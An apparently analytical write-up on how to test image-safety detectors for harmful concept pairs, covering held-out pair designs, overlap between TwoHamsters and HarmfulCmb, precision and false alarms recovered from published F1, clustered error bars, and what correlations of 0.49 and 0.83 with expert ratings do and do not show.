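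If the tester also removes pictures that show only a mosque or only a pig, both concepts become new to the classifier, and the test measures how it handles new concepts rather than a new pairing of familiar ones. Anyone who reports results on held-out pairs should therefore say whether pictures of each concept on its own stayed in training.

### A full design

A full design varies whether each concept is new and includes both an unsafe and a safe picture of each pair. The table below assumes the detector was trained on every TwoHamsters pair except "child and wine bottle". The policy forbids pictures of minors holding alcohol or tobacco, and of people drinking while in charge of a vehicle. "Seen" means the concept appeared in unsafe training pictures.

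| First concept | Second concept | Pair | Unsafe picture | Safe picture with both concepts | Shortcuts that could flag both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (seen) | Wine bottle (seen) | trained | The driver drinks from the bottle at the wheel | The bottle is among groceries in the open boot | Pair memorisation, single concept, two-concept count, theme |
| Child (seen) | Wine bottle (seen) | new | The child drinks from the bottle | The parents have the bottle at a family dinner | Single concept, two-concept count, theme |
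| Child (seen) | Cigar (unseen) | new | The child smokes the cigar | A grandfather smokes the cigar while the child plays | Single concept (child), theme |
| Motorcycle (unseen) | Wine bottle (seen) | new | The rider drinks from the bottle on the road | The bottle sticks out of a parked motorcycle's luggage box | Single concept (wine bottle), theme |
| Speedboat (unseen) | Beer can (unseen) | new | The person steering drinks from the can | Unopened cans stand on an empty, moored boat | Theme |

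A detector that recognises the harmful relation will flag the unsafe picture and pass the safe one in every row. If it flags both pictures in the first row and neither in the others, it has probably memorised pairs. If it flags both pictures in the first two rows and neither below, that suggests it relies on a two-concept count. Results are harder to predict for a detector that relies on theme resemblance, because a safe picture may look enough like harmless training scenes to pass.

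An object left out of training may still resemble one the detector has seen. A CLIP encoder represents cigars and cigarettes similarly, so a head that reacts to cigarettes may also react to a cigar it never trained on. The tester should also show the detector each new object alone, to check that it doesn't flag the object for some other reason. Each row needs several different pairs, because 200 pictures of children with wine bottles still test only one pair.

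A tester can't choose the training set for somebody else's detector but can use the published list of training pairs to fill the rows. For a detector trained on all of TwoHamsters, "child and cigarette" and "child and car" would work for the second row, provided no other training data contained them.

A tester who can retrain MCCU-ViT can also hold out each of the 51 pairs in turn. The encoder is frozen, according to the paper, so its output for each picture needs computing only once. Retraining the small heads then takes little compute. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of its combinations of object properties for testing and trains on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest. A safety tester could likewise keep ten pairs for testing and train on 40, 20 and then 10 of the others, to find out how much success depends on the variety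 of pairs in training.

### Is HarmfulCmb really unseen?

To test MCCU-ViT outside TwoHamsters, Zhang and colleagues used 500 samples from another dataset, HarmfulCmb. They describe the dataset's concept combinations as "completely unseen" by the detector.

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) created HarmfulCmb for their work on image generators, *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They wanted to stop a generator from drawing a harmful combination while leaving it able to draw the separate concepts. The dataset covers ten themes. ChatGPT 4 wrote combinations for each theme as short texts, Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures, and people checked that each picture showed the intended harm. Nie and colleagues repeated these steps until every theme had 100 texts. In their experiments, they used one text per theme to modify the generator and the other 99 to test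 whether the change had spread to the rest of the theme.

The 1,000 texts are therefore much less varied than you would expect from their number. For example, "Child holding a cigarette" and "Child lighting a cigarette" are two samples from the same theme. The next table compares the themes with the 51 pairs in TwoHamsters.

| HarmfulCmb theme | Related pairs in TwoHamsters | What is new |
|---|---|---|
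| Underage drinking | Child and wine bottle | Neither the pair nor its concepts |
| Drinking and driving | Car and wine bottle | Neither the pair nor its concepts |
| Muslims and pork | Muslim and pork | Neither the pair nor its concepts |
| Underage smoking | Campus and cigarette; four pairs with a child | The pair |
| Underage driving | Three pairs with a car; four with a child | The pair |
| Muslims and drinking | Two pairs with a Muslim; four with a wine bottle | The pair |
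| Underage weapon use | Four pairs with a child | The pair and the gun |
| Underage labour | Four pairs with a child | The pair and the workplace |
| Schools and weapons | Flame and school | The pair and the gun |
| Pregnant women and smoking | Campus and cigarette | The pair and the pregnant woman |

Three themes match a trained pair. Three more combine two concepts already in other unsafe pairs, and the remaining four contain one such concept. No theme consists of two new concepts, so "completely unseen" can describe the pictures, and perhaps the pairs, but not the concepts in them.

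The 500 samples may overlap with the trained pairs, but nobody has shown that they do. Zhang and colleagues don't say which themes they used. If they drew equally from all ten, 150 samples came from the three themes that match trained pairs. A random draw from the 1,000 texts would almost certainly have included some from those themes too. But they could also have drawn all 500 from the other seven themes, which contain 700 texts.

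Samples can share a theme without repeating the same object pair. One text about underage drinking describes a teenager with a cocktail, which is strictly a different pair from a child with a wine bottle. A tester who counts it as new should still expect the encoder to represent the two similarly.

The two papers also describe the dataset differently. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues list HarmfulCmb as having about 3,000 prompts and no human check, while Nie and colleagues describe 1,000 texts that people had screened. Zhang and colleagues may have used a different file or made a mistake in the table. Either way, a list of the 500 samples would be more useful than the dataset's name.

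Checking that list against the 51 pairs would not be enough, because MCCU-ViT may also have trained on auxiliary safety datasets. The first version of the paper reports 300,000 image-text pairs in total, and TwoHamsters alone could have supplied that many only if it had about 17 pictures per prompt. The other datasets may well have contained examples of underage smoking or guns in schools. The encoder had also trained on DataComp-1B, which has more than a billion captioned web images and very probably includes children near wine bottles. Those images had no safety labels, so they could not have taught the detector that the pair is unsafe, but they mean that the pair could have been new only to the heads.

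A tester looking for overlap has to match meanings as well as words, since a search for "child" would miss "kid", "minor" and "teen". Nie and colleagues built a tool that could help. One language model lists a combination's separate concepts, equivalent phrases and more specific cases, and a second model checks the list. For "kids drink wine", the first model wrongly included "youth drinks beverage", which would also cover a child drinking milk, and the second narrowed it to alcoholic drinks. A tester could run such a tool over the names and captions in both datasets, then check the closest matches by eye. Captions can omit things in the background, so the tester should also search the training pictures themselves for both concepts.

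Even if the 500 samples contain no trained pair, HarmfulCmb covers only half of the full design, because every combination in it is meant to be harmful and Nie and colleagues supply no safe pictures of the same concepts. Zhang and colleagues report a moderate correlation with human ratings on HarmfulCmb, but this could come partly from a detector that reacts to children, cigarettes or wine bottles wherever they appear.

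## Scoring detectors on pairs they have not seen

It is unclear how many of the HarmfulCmb pairs were new to MCCU-ViT. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on two other detectors in the second version of their paper. They fine-tuned each detector on a random split of TwoHamsters and, separately, on a pair-disjoint split, and measured how many unsafe pictures it flagged. As a baseline, they also tested existing filters without fine-tuning.

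### Existing filters

Without modification, Q16 flagged 52.93% of the unsafe pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 46.86%. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, which mainly targets sexual imagery, flagged none.

Recall varies widely between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. The first version of the paper, which reports almost the same overall recall for Q16, breaks the results down into ten categories. Q16 flagged 92% of the violent pictures but only 8% of the sexual ones. LlavaGuard flagged 76% of the self-harm pictures but only 9% of those about public health, probably one picture out of 11.

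These results don't show whether the filters memorise pairs. A filter could miss "mosque and pig" because its policy doesn't cover religious insults, or because nothing in its training data resembled the picture. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to missing training data, not to the filters' designs. They point out that MCCU-ViT and MCCU-VLM are only slightly modified versions of MultiHeaded and LlavaGuard, yet reached 99.49% and 98.63% recall on familiar pairs after training on TwoHamsters.

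As with TwoHamsters, recall was low when Lv and colleagues tested images that are harmful only as a group. Llama Guard 4, Meta's dedicated safety model, flagged just 16 of 287 unsafe groups.

### What fine-tuning changed

The two fine-tuned detectors were MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, a detector from Qu and colleagues. The table gives their recall.

| Detector | Off the shelf | Fine-tuned, random split | Fine-tuned, pair-disjoint split |
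|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Much of the improvement carried over to new pairs. MultiHeaded gained 69 points on the random split and 47 on the pair-disjoint split, about two thirds as much. PerspectiveVision gained three quarters as much on the pair-disjoint split as on the random one. A detector that had only memorised a list of pairs would have stayed close to its original recall on pairs outside the list, so these two must have learned something else, though not necessarily the harmful relation.

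The table also shows that recall was 22 points lower for MultiHeaded and 15 points lower for PerspectiveVision when the pairs were new. Reporting only the random split would have greatly overstated how well either detector handles new pairs.

The 15 to 22 point gap in recall may not be entirely due to whether the detector had seen the pairs, because the two splits may differ in other ways. The random split tests all 51 pairs, while the pair-disjoint split tests only the held-out half, which may be harder. The training sets may differ too. If the random split put 80% of the prompts in training, as in the filter tests, its detector trained on more unsafe pictures and about twice as many pairs. A fairer comparison would train both versions on the same number of pictures and test them on the same pairs.

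### Recovering the false alarms

Recall can also rise because a detector flags more of everything. For MultiHeaded, the published F1 shows how far this may have happened. It was 77.49% on the random split and 57.65% on the pair-disjoint one. Solving the F1 formula for precision (P), with R for recall, gives

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1).

Precision is 0.7749 × 0.9056 ÷ (1.8112 − 0.7749) = 68% on the random split and 0.5765 × 0.6826 ÷ (1.3652 − 0.5765) = 50% on the pair-disjoint split. This calculation assumes that F1 and recall both refer to the unsafe class and come from the same pooled pictures. It would not hold if the published F1 were an average over categories.

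On new pairs, half of the pictures that MultiHeaded flagged were safe, so its precision was 50%. Whether that is good depends on the share of test pictures that were unsafe, because a detector that flags at random has a precision equal to that share.

The scores for the off-the-shelf filters imply that about 92% of the test pictures were unsafe. Testing on a fifth of the 5,851 harmful-pair prompts and a fifth of the 500 safe multi-concept prompts would give that share, with about 1,170 unsafe pictures and 100 safe ones. The scores also imply that Q16, LlavaGuard, MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision each flagged about 1% of the safe items, while a filter that reads the prompt instead of the picture flagged about 35%. If there were only 100 safe pictures, 1% is a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

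The fine-tuned detectors can't have been scored on a test set in which 92% of the pictures were unsafe. On such a set, flagging 68.26% of the unsafe pictures would have given MultiHeaded a precision of 89% even if it had also flagged every safe picture. At that recall, a precision of 50% is possible only if at most 59% of the test pictures were unsafe.

The likeliest explanation is that the fine-tuning test included the single-concept pictures, since TwoHamsters has two single-concept prompts for every harmful-pair prompt. The false-alarm rate is

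false-alarm rate = R × (1 − P) ÷ (P × k),

where k is the number of safe pictures per unsafe one. The next table shows how much the answer depends on k.

| Safe pictures per unsafe one | False alarms, random split | False alarms, pair-disjoint split | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 69% | 67% |
| 2 (assumed here) | 22% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% | 33% |

If there were two safe pictures for each unsafe one, MultiHeaded missed more unsafe pictures and flagged more safe ones on new pairs. If the numbers were equal, it flagged 68% of the unsafe pictures and 69% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. The claim that much of the learning carries over to new pairs therefore depends on a class balance that readers have to guess.

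Comparing recall alone also understates the loss. Under the two-to-one assumption, a developer could raise the threshold on new pairs until the false-alarm rate fell from 34% back to 22%. If the scores of safe and unsafe pictures follow bell curves of equal width, recall would then drop from 68% to about 54%, which is 37 points below the random split instead of 22.

False alarms matter even more when the detector is deployed. If one picture in 100 were unsafe and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the pictures it flagged would be unsafe.

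### Scores that simple rules can reach

A detector's F1 score means little until we know what a trivial rule, such as flagging every picture, would get on the same test. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) showed that flagging everything maximises F1 for a classifier whose output carries no information. On the off-the-shelf test, where 92% of the pictures are unsafe, this rule would give an F1 of about 96%, which is higher than the best filter's 94.4%.

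The table below compares several rules on held-out pairs, assuming that every picture of a pair comes with one safe picture of each concept alone. This assumption also applies to the MultiHeaded rows.

| Rule or detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Flag half the pictures at random | 50% | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Flag only pairs from training | 0% | 0% | none flagged | 0% |
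| Flag the second concept of any pair | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Flag any two listed concepts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MultiHeaded, pair-disjoint split | 68% | 34% | 50% | 58% |
| MultiHeaded, random split (for comparison) | 91% | 22% | 68% | 77% |

On new pairs, MultiHeaded scored an F1 of 58%, only eight points more than flagging every picture would score. Flagging every picture with a wine bottle, a pig or another second concept would have scored higher. That rule needs the full list of concepts, which a detector doesn't receive, but it shows that an F1 of 58% is possible without checking for both concepts in a pair.

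The two-concept count is more worrying because it scores 100% without using any information about harm. A detector could improve from 58% to 95% on this test by learning to count objects.

F1 scores are also hard to compare across tests because they depend on the share of positive cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises F1 for this and recommends the average of recall and the share of safe items passed. A detector that flags everything scores 50% on this measure, whatever the share of positive cases. Under the two-to-one assumption, MultiHeaded scores 84% on the random split and 67% on the pair-disjoint split.

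Testers who prefer F1 can convert it to a common balance. A formula in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reduces to

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R + k × false-alarm rate).

If the new pairs had the same class balance as the off-the-shelf test, MultiHeaded's F1 on them would be 80% instead of 58%, with the same error rates. Flagging every image would score higher, at 96%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes similar adjustments for precision and related scores.

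Choosing a detector's threshold to maximise F1 also tends to make worse detectors flag more safe pictures. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can achieve. A detector that can reach only 58% would therefore flag any picture with at least a 29% chance of being unsafe.

A detector's score can look much less impressive when compared with a trivial baseline, such as flagging everything. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on a larger benchmark of 8,187 image-text combinations, 33% of them unsafe. GLM-4.1V had an F1 of 99.8% on the older MSTS benchmark, but its accuracy and F1 there are consistent with a test that has no safe examples, on which flagging everything would score 100%. On VLSU its F1 was 51.9%, compared with 49% for flagging everything. Together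 with its accuracy of 40.8%, this implies that it flagged about 97% of the unsafe combinations and 87% of the rest, assuming both scores cover the whole dataset.

### Why the number of pairs sets the uncertainty

With one picture per prompt, half of the 51 pairs could supply nearly 2,900 unsafe test pictures. If we treat those pictures as independent, the 95% margin of error on MultiHeaded's 68% recall would be less than two points.

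Pictures of the same object pair are not independent. If a detector misses one picture of a child drinking wine, it will probably miss others. A hundred more pictures of that pair give a more precise estimate of the detector's recall on it but add little information about other pairs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage. Miller's correction adds a term for related items to the usual standard error, SE:

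SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In the extreme case, each group counts as a single observation. On one reading test, the corrected error was about three times the usual one.

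For held-out pairs, a rough version of the correction is enough. It estimates the standard error of recall as the standard deviation across pairs divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the spread could be large, since Q16's recall had a standard deviation of 28 points across the ten harm categories. If recall varied by 30 points across 25 held-out pairs, the standard error would be 30 ÷ √25 = 6 points, giving a margin of error of about 12 points. Generating ten times as many pictures of the same pairs would barely change that margin.

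MultiHeaded's recall on new pairs could then plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. Its 22-point drop would probably still be real, but PerspectiveVision's 15-point drop would be only just distinguishable from zero. If both detectors had the same pairs held out, the two drops are not independent evidence. The seven-point difference between the drops is too small to show that one detector relies more on memorised pairs than the other.

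Repeating the experiment with different halves would let a tester hold out each of the 51 pairs in some runs and include it in training in others. The tester could then compare the detector's recall on each pair when it is new and when it is familiar, always using pictures outside the training set. This would largely cancel out differences in difficulty between pairs, and it would let the tester average the drop in recall over 51 pairs instead of 25. If the drop varied by 20 points from pair to pair, the margin of error would be about six points.

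Twenty such splits are not independent, though, because they reuse the same 51 pairs. Some pairs also share a concept, so a detector that responds unusually to children would give unusual results on several pairs at once. A cautious tester would group pairs that share a concept when calculating the error.

Miller also recommends comparing two models item by item when they are scored on the same test, since the same items tend to be hard for both. Here, that means subtracting one detector's score from the other's on each pair, then averaging the differences. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for clustered and paired calculations of this kind. It was designed for language models, but the data here have the same format, with one row per picture and a column naming its pair.

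### Newer guard models

Among newer studies, the one by Lv and colleagues comes closest to testing a detector on new combinations. They trained MiShield-8B to recognise harm across several images by fine-tuning a general vision-language model on 2,294 groups of images, half of them safe, with short explanations of how the images relate. They reserved whole categories of harm for evaluation to test the model on unfamiliar harms.

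MiShield was 91.1% accurate on familiar categories and 86.7% accurate on those held out of training. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, scored 70.6% and 63.5%, so fine-tuning helped at least as much on unfamiliar harms. MiShield's result is much better than MultiHeaded's. Its test was also harder in one respect, because the pair-disjoint split lets the detector train on other pairs with the same kind of harm.

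The published scores suggest that the extra errors were again false alarms. If the reserved test was half safe and half unsafe, MiShield's recall was about 92% on both tests, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to about 19%. Lv and colleagues describe errors of this kind, in which the model links harmless images into an unsafe story. In one, it mistook a meat market and a set of anatomical models for a trade in human organs.

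The test does not exclude every shortcut. Most of the unsafe groups came from one generation process, and holding out a category for testing doesn't remove features that the process gives to all categories. The categories may also share objects.

Palaskar and colleagues tested general-purpose models without training them or giving them examples from the benchmark. Accuracy was about 90% when the image and the text were each unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when both were safe alone and unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on the combined input, the model had classified both parts correctly, so recognising the parts was not enough. Instructions to assess the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8% to 54.4% but did not help Gemini 2.5.

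Average scores on standard benchmarks don't separate combinations that were in a model's training data from those that weren't, so a high average doesn't settle whether the model memorised them. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 91% across several image-safety datasets for a guard model that adapts to different policies. Hateful memes, where the harm often depends on both the picture and its caption, were the hardest set for every model tested, and none scored above 87% on them.

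### What to report

Reporting recall for each pair is the most useful addition, because very different detectors can have the same average. With 25 held-out pairs, a recall of 68% could mean 68% on each pair, or 100% on 17 pairs and 0% on the other eight. The second pattern would suggest that the detector handles only pairs that resemble those in its training set. A tester could check this by listing the closest training pair beside each result.

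False alarms also need separate figures for safe pictures of one concept and safe pictures of both. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Held-out pair | Recall | False alarms, one concept | False alarms, both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and wine bottle | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| Car and wine bottle | 80% | 4% | 15% |
| Syringe and white powder | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 60% | 4% | 35% |

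For the three pairs, safe pictures containing both concepts might show, respectively, a family dinner, shopping in a car boot, and a baker's icing syringe beside a bowl of flour. The detector has the highest recall on the first pair, but it flags nearly every picture with a child and a wine bottle, including the family dinners. On the second pair it mostly distinguishes harmful pictures from harmless ones, and on the third it flags almost nothing. These differences would not be visible in the average recall or the 4% false-alarm rate on single concepts.

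The report should also give the number of safe and unsafe pictures for each pair, so that readers can recalculate precision for a different ratio of safe to unsafe pictures. It should include the trivial rules' scores on the same pictures. The number of pairs should appear beside the number of pictures, as Miller recommends for any grouped test. The tester should fix the threshold before scoring the held-out pairs, using other pairs that were also absent from training. A threshold chosen on training pairs may not suit new ones, and one chosen on the test pairs would make the detector look better than it is.

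## What a correlation of 0.49 or 0.83 with human ratings shows

Recall and F1 treat each verdict as either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also compared MCCU-ViT with people on a finer scale. Three experts rated 1,000 pictures, 500 each from TwoHamsters and HarmfulCmb, from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe), and the detector scored the same pictures. The detector's scores correlated with the experts' consensus ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters and 0.49 on HarmfulCmb. The second figure is a transfer correlation, because HarmfulCmb is unlike the detector's training data.

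Zhang and colleagues call the correlation of 0.49 "moderate" and conclude from it that MCCU-ViT captures transferable patterns of risk and does not merely memorise object pairs.

The study provides stronger evidence against pure pair memorisation than for the detector responding to risk. A detector that only looked up listed pairs would give every unlisted pair the same low score, and a constant score can't correlate with anything. So if none of the 500 HarmfulCmb pictures showed a trained pair, a correlation of 0.49 rules out pure pair memorisation. But it doesn't show that the detector responds to risk, because the detector could reach 0.49 by responding to much simpler things.

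### What went into the two figures

The three raters were probably among the paper's authors, since Zhang and colleagues state that they did all the manual annotation used to validate TwoHamsters. If so, the raters would have known which pairs the taxonomy lists, and may have rated a listed pair such as "banana and milk" as more harmful than an outsider would. The ratings and the detector's training labels would then reflect the same people's judgement, which would raise the correlation on TwoHamsters.

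Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the 500 TwoHamsters pictures came from the detector's training set, or how many of them showed a single harmless concept. They also give no formula for the score. In the first version of the paper, the detector labels a picture unsafe only if the safety head outputs "unsafe" and the two concept heads detect both requested concepts. That rule can't work for guns or pregnant women, which appear in HarmfulCmb but not in the published taxonomy. The score for those pictures presumably came from the safety head alone, so the detector may have calculated the scores behind the two correlations in different ways.

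### What r measures

Both headline figures are values of Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the detector's score for picture i, yᵢ is the picture's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

A picture adds to the numerator of r when its score and rating are both above average or both below it. Dividing by the spread of the scores and ratings keeps r between −1 and 1. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on how the scores and ratings order the pictures.

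The first two rows of the table are published figures. The others are calculations from r.

| | TwoHamsters | HarmfulCmb |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.8322 | 0.4904 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.7751 | 0.5267 |
| 95% interval for r | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Shared variance, r² | 69% | 24% |
| Equivalent accuracy on yes-or-no labels | 92% | 75% |
| Chance that the higher-rated of two pictures also has the higher score | 81% | 66% |

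Shared variance is the proportion of the variation in ratings explained by the best straight-line prediction from the detector's scores. On HarmfulCmb, 76% of the variation remains unexplained. Knowing the detector's score reduces the typical error in guessing a picture's rating by only 13%, compared with 45% on TwoHamsters.

The equivalent accuracy applies to a simpler case in which the raters and the detector both answer yes or no, half of the pictures are unsafe, and the detector misses harms as often as it raises false alarms. Accuracy is then (1 + r) ÷ 2. The last row assumes that scores and ratings jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the chance is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π. Guessing would give 50% in both rows. Neither row was measured, but they show that 0.49 is far from reliable agreement on individual pictures.

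The intervals use Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for n independent pictures. Pictures drawn from a few themes are not independent. Suppose the 500 HarmfulCmb pictures included 50 from each of the ten themes, and the products in the formula for r had a correlation of 0.1 within a theme. The variance of r would grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 pictures would give about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the interval for the correlation of 0.49 would widen to 0.31 to 0.64. If each theme counted as only one observation, which is the extreme case, the interval would run from −0.20 to 0.86.

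Zhang and colleagues also report a p-value of about 10⁻³¹ for HarmfulCmb. This is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the true correlation were zero and the pictures were independent. The value is small mainly because the sample is large. With 500 pictures, even an r of 0.09 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is a reason to reject zero correlation, but not a reason to think that the correlation is high or that risk explains it.

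The published p-value for TwoHamsters, 2.33 × 10⁻¹¹⁸, doesn't quite fit the stated sample of 500 pictures. An r of 0.8322 would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁹ with 500 pictures, and the published value corresponds to about 456. Perhaps some pictures dropped out of the analysis, but the confidence interval for r would hardly change with the smaller sample.

The word "moderate" comes from rules of thumb. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large in behavioural research, for use when researchers had no better standard. Some textbooks start "moderate" at 0.4 and others at 0.5, so 0.49 is nearly large on Cohen's scale but weak in the textbooks that start at 0.5. A more useful comparison would be how well another detector's ratings, or one expert's, correlate with the other experts' ratings on the same 500 pictures.

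### A pair lookup could score 0.83

A detector that doesn't distinguish degrees of harm could also achieve the correlation of 0.83, so this result doesn't show that MCCU-ViT rates degrees of harm much as people do.

Suppose half of the TwoHamsters pictures show a listed pair and have an average rating of 4.5, while the other half show a single concept and have an average rating of 1.5. Within each half, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A simple lookup outputs 1 for a listed pair and 0 for anything else. The difference between the halves contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the ratings, and the variation within them contributes 1, so

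r = √[2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 1)] = 0.83.

The ratings are invented, but this lookup would match the published figure without distinguishing a mildly suggestive picture from a very harmful one. If its scores also varied slightly at random within each half, Spearman's ρ would be lower than r, as in the published results for TwoHamsters.

The example depends on the sample containing many single-concept pictures. If all 500 came from harmful-pair prompts, a lookup would need another source of variation to produce the correlation, such as pictures where the generator had failed to draw one of the objects. A scatter plot of scores against ratings would help show whether the detector is using a lookup. Two clumps with no slope inside them would suggest that it is, while a slope within the harmful pictures would suggest that it had learned something about severity.

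### Other ways to reach 0.49

A lookup might also have contributed to the lower correlation, because three of the ten HarmfulCmb themes match trained pairs. Suppose the sample covers all ten themes equally, and the detector's correlation with the raters is 0.83 on those three and zero on the other seven. If every theme has the same average and spread of scores and ratings, the overall correlation is

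0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.25.

Overlap at that level would not by itself explain the correlation of 0.49. The overall correlation would rise to 0.49 if both the detector and the raters scored the three familiar themes, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the others. There is no particular reason to expect the raters to do this, since one of the three themes is Muslims and pork and the unfamiliar themes include children with guns.

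The published correlation of 0.49 is easier to explain if the detector learned the separate concepts than if it memorised pairs. In six of the ten themes, both concepts had appeared in unsafe training pairs, either together or apart. If the correlation were 0.83 on those six themes and zero on the other four, the average would be 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50. Such a detector would handle new combinations of familiar concepts but fail when one of the concepts was new. That would go beyond memorising pairs, but a detector that only counted how many of the two concepts were present could produce the same result if the ratings depended mainly on whether both objects were there.

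A detector could also get there with a single concept. Five of the ten themes concern minors, and Nie and colleagues list the dataset's focus on minors as a limitation. Suppose the raters give pictures from those five themes an average of 4.5 and the rest an average of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group. A detector that gives one score to any picture with a child and a lower score to any picture without one would then have a correlation of

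√[0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.81)] = 0.49.

It would have matched the published figure without checking for a bottle, a cigarette or a gun.

The ratings may also reflect whether the image generator included everything in the prompt. If the prompt is for a child with a cigarette and the generator leaves out the cigarette, raters will probably call the picture safe. Suppose an object is missing from one picture in ten, this lowers those pictures' ratings by two points on average, and ratings otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that checks only whether both objects are present would then have a correlation of √[0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1)] = 0.51 with the ratings.

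Older generators often fail in this way. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 41% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures from harmful-pair prompts did not count as harmful, either because a concept was missing or because the detector judged the picture safe. Nie and colleagues used the same generator. They screened the texts, which should reduce failures, but a new picture from the same text can still lack an object.

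If MCCU-ViT's auxiliary training data covered some of the new themes, the safety head may have been recognising harms from that data rather than applying what it learned from the TwoHamsters pairs. A developer could check this by training a second copy on the auxiliary data alone and correlating its scores with the same ratings. If the copy's correlation was also about 0.49, the TwoHamsters pictures would have contributed little to the transfer.

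Several of these effects may be present at once, and none of them requires a detector to distinguish a child drinking wine from a child sitting near a bottle. Calculating the correlation separately for each theme would help to distinguish these effects. For example, a detector that reacts only to children would have no correlation with the ratings within "underage drinking", where nearly every picture shows a child. To separate object detection from sensitivity to harm, a tester could have people record which objects are visible in each picture, then recalculate the correlation using only the pictures that contain both objects in the pair.

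### Why 0.49 may be too low

Two common problems with rating studies make a correlation smaller than the underlying agreement. The first is noise in the ratings. Statisticians define reliability as the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error, and the observed correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores).

A detector normally gives the same picture the same score every time, so its scores have a reliability of 1. The reliability of the ratings is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely the raters in this study agreed. If any two raters' scores correlated at 0.5, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of (3 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. The true correlation would then be 0.49 ÷ √0.75 = 0.57.

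Noise in the ratings probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.49 and 0.83. For it to do so, the three raters' scores on HarmfulCmb would have to correlate with one another at only about 0.15, even if the TwoHamsters ratings were perfectly reliable. That would be very poor agreement for experts judging underage drinking and guns in schools.

A narrow range of ratings is a more plausible explanation. Every text in HarmfulCmb describes something harmful, so most of the ratings may be 4 or 5, whereas TwoHamsters also includes many harmless pictures. A narrow range lowers r even if the detector is equally good on both sets. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than in the general population.

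If the scores follow the same straight line with the same scatter in both sets, r ÷ √(1 − r²) is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings. This quantity is 1.50 for TwoHamsters and 0.56 for HarmfulCmb, so the whole difference in correlation could be explained if the TwoHamsters ratings were 2.7 times as spread out as the HarmfulCmb ratings. In the invented TwoHamsters example above, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. For spread to explain the whole difference, the HarmfulCmb ratings would need a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is quite possible if most of them are 4 or 5.

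The fall from 0.83 to 0.49 therefore doesn't measure how much MCCU-ViT had memorised. Publishing the standard deviation of the ratings in each set would let readers correct for differences in range, but the corrected correlations would not show which rule the detector uses. Noisy ratings and a narrow range can also weaken the correlation of a shortcut, such as reacting to children, so correcting for them may raise the shortcut's correlation too.

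### Correlation does not depend on the threshold

A detector's scores can correlate perfectly with human ratings even if the detector is useless as a filter. Each of the three invented detectors below flags any picture it scores above 0.5.

| Human rating | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
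| Correlation with ratings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pictures flagged | the two unsafe ones | none | all four |

B's scores are half of A's, and C's are B's plus 0.5. The formula for r subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so halving the scores or adding 0.5 doesn't change r.

If MCCU-ViT's combining rule gives listed pairs a very high score and uses only the safety head's score for new pairs, its scores could be lower across HarmfulCmb. The detector would then miss many harmful pictures at its usual threshold, even though its ranking agreed moderately well with the experts' ratings. Zhang and colleagues give no recall or false-alarm rate for HarmfulCmb, so it is unclear whether this happened.

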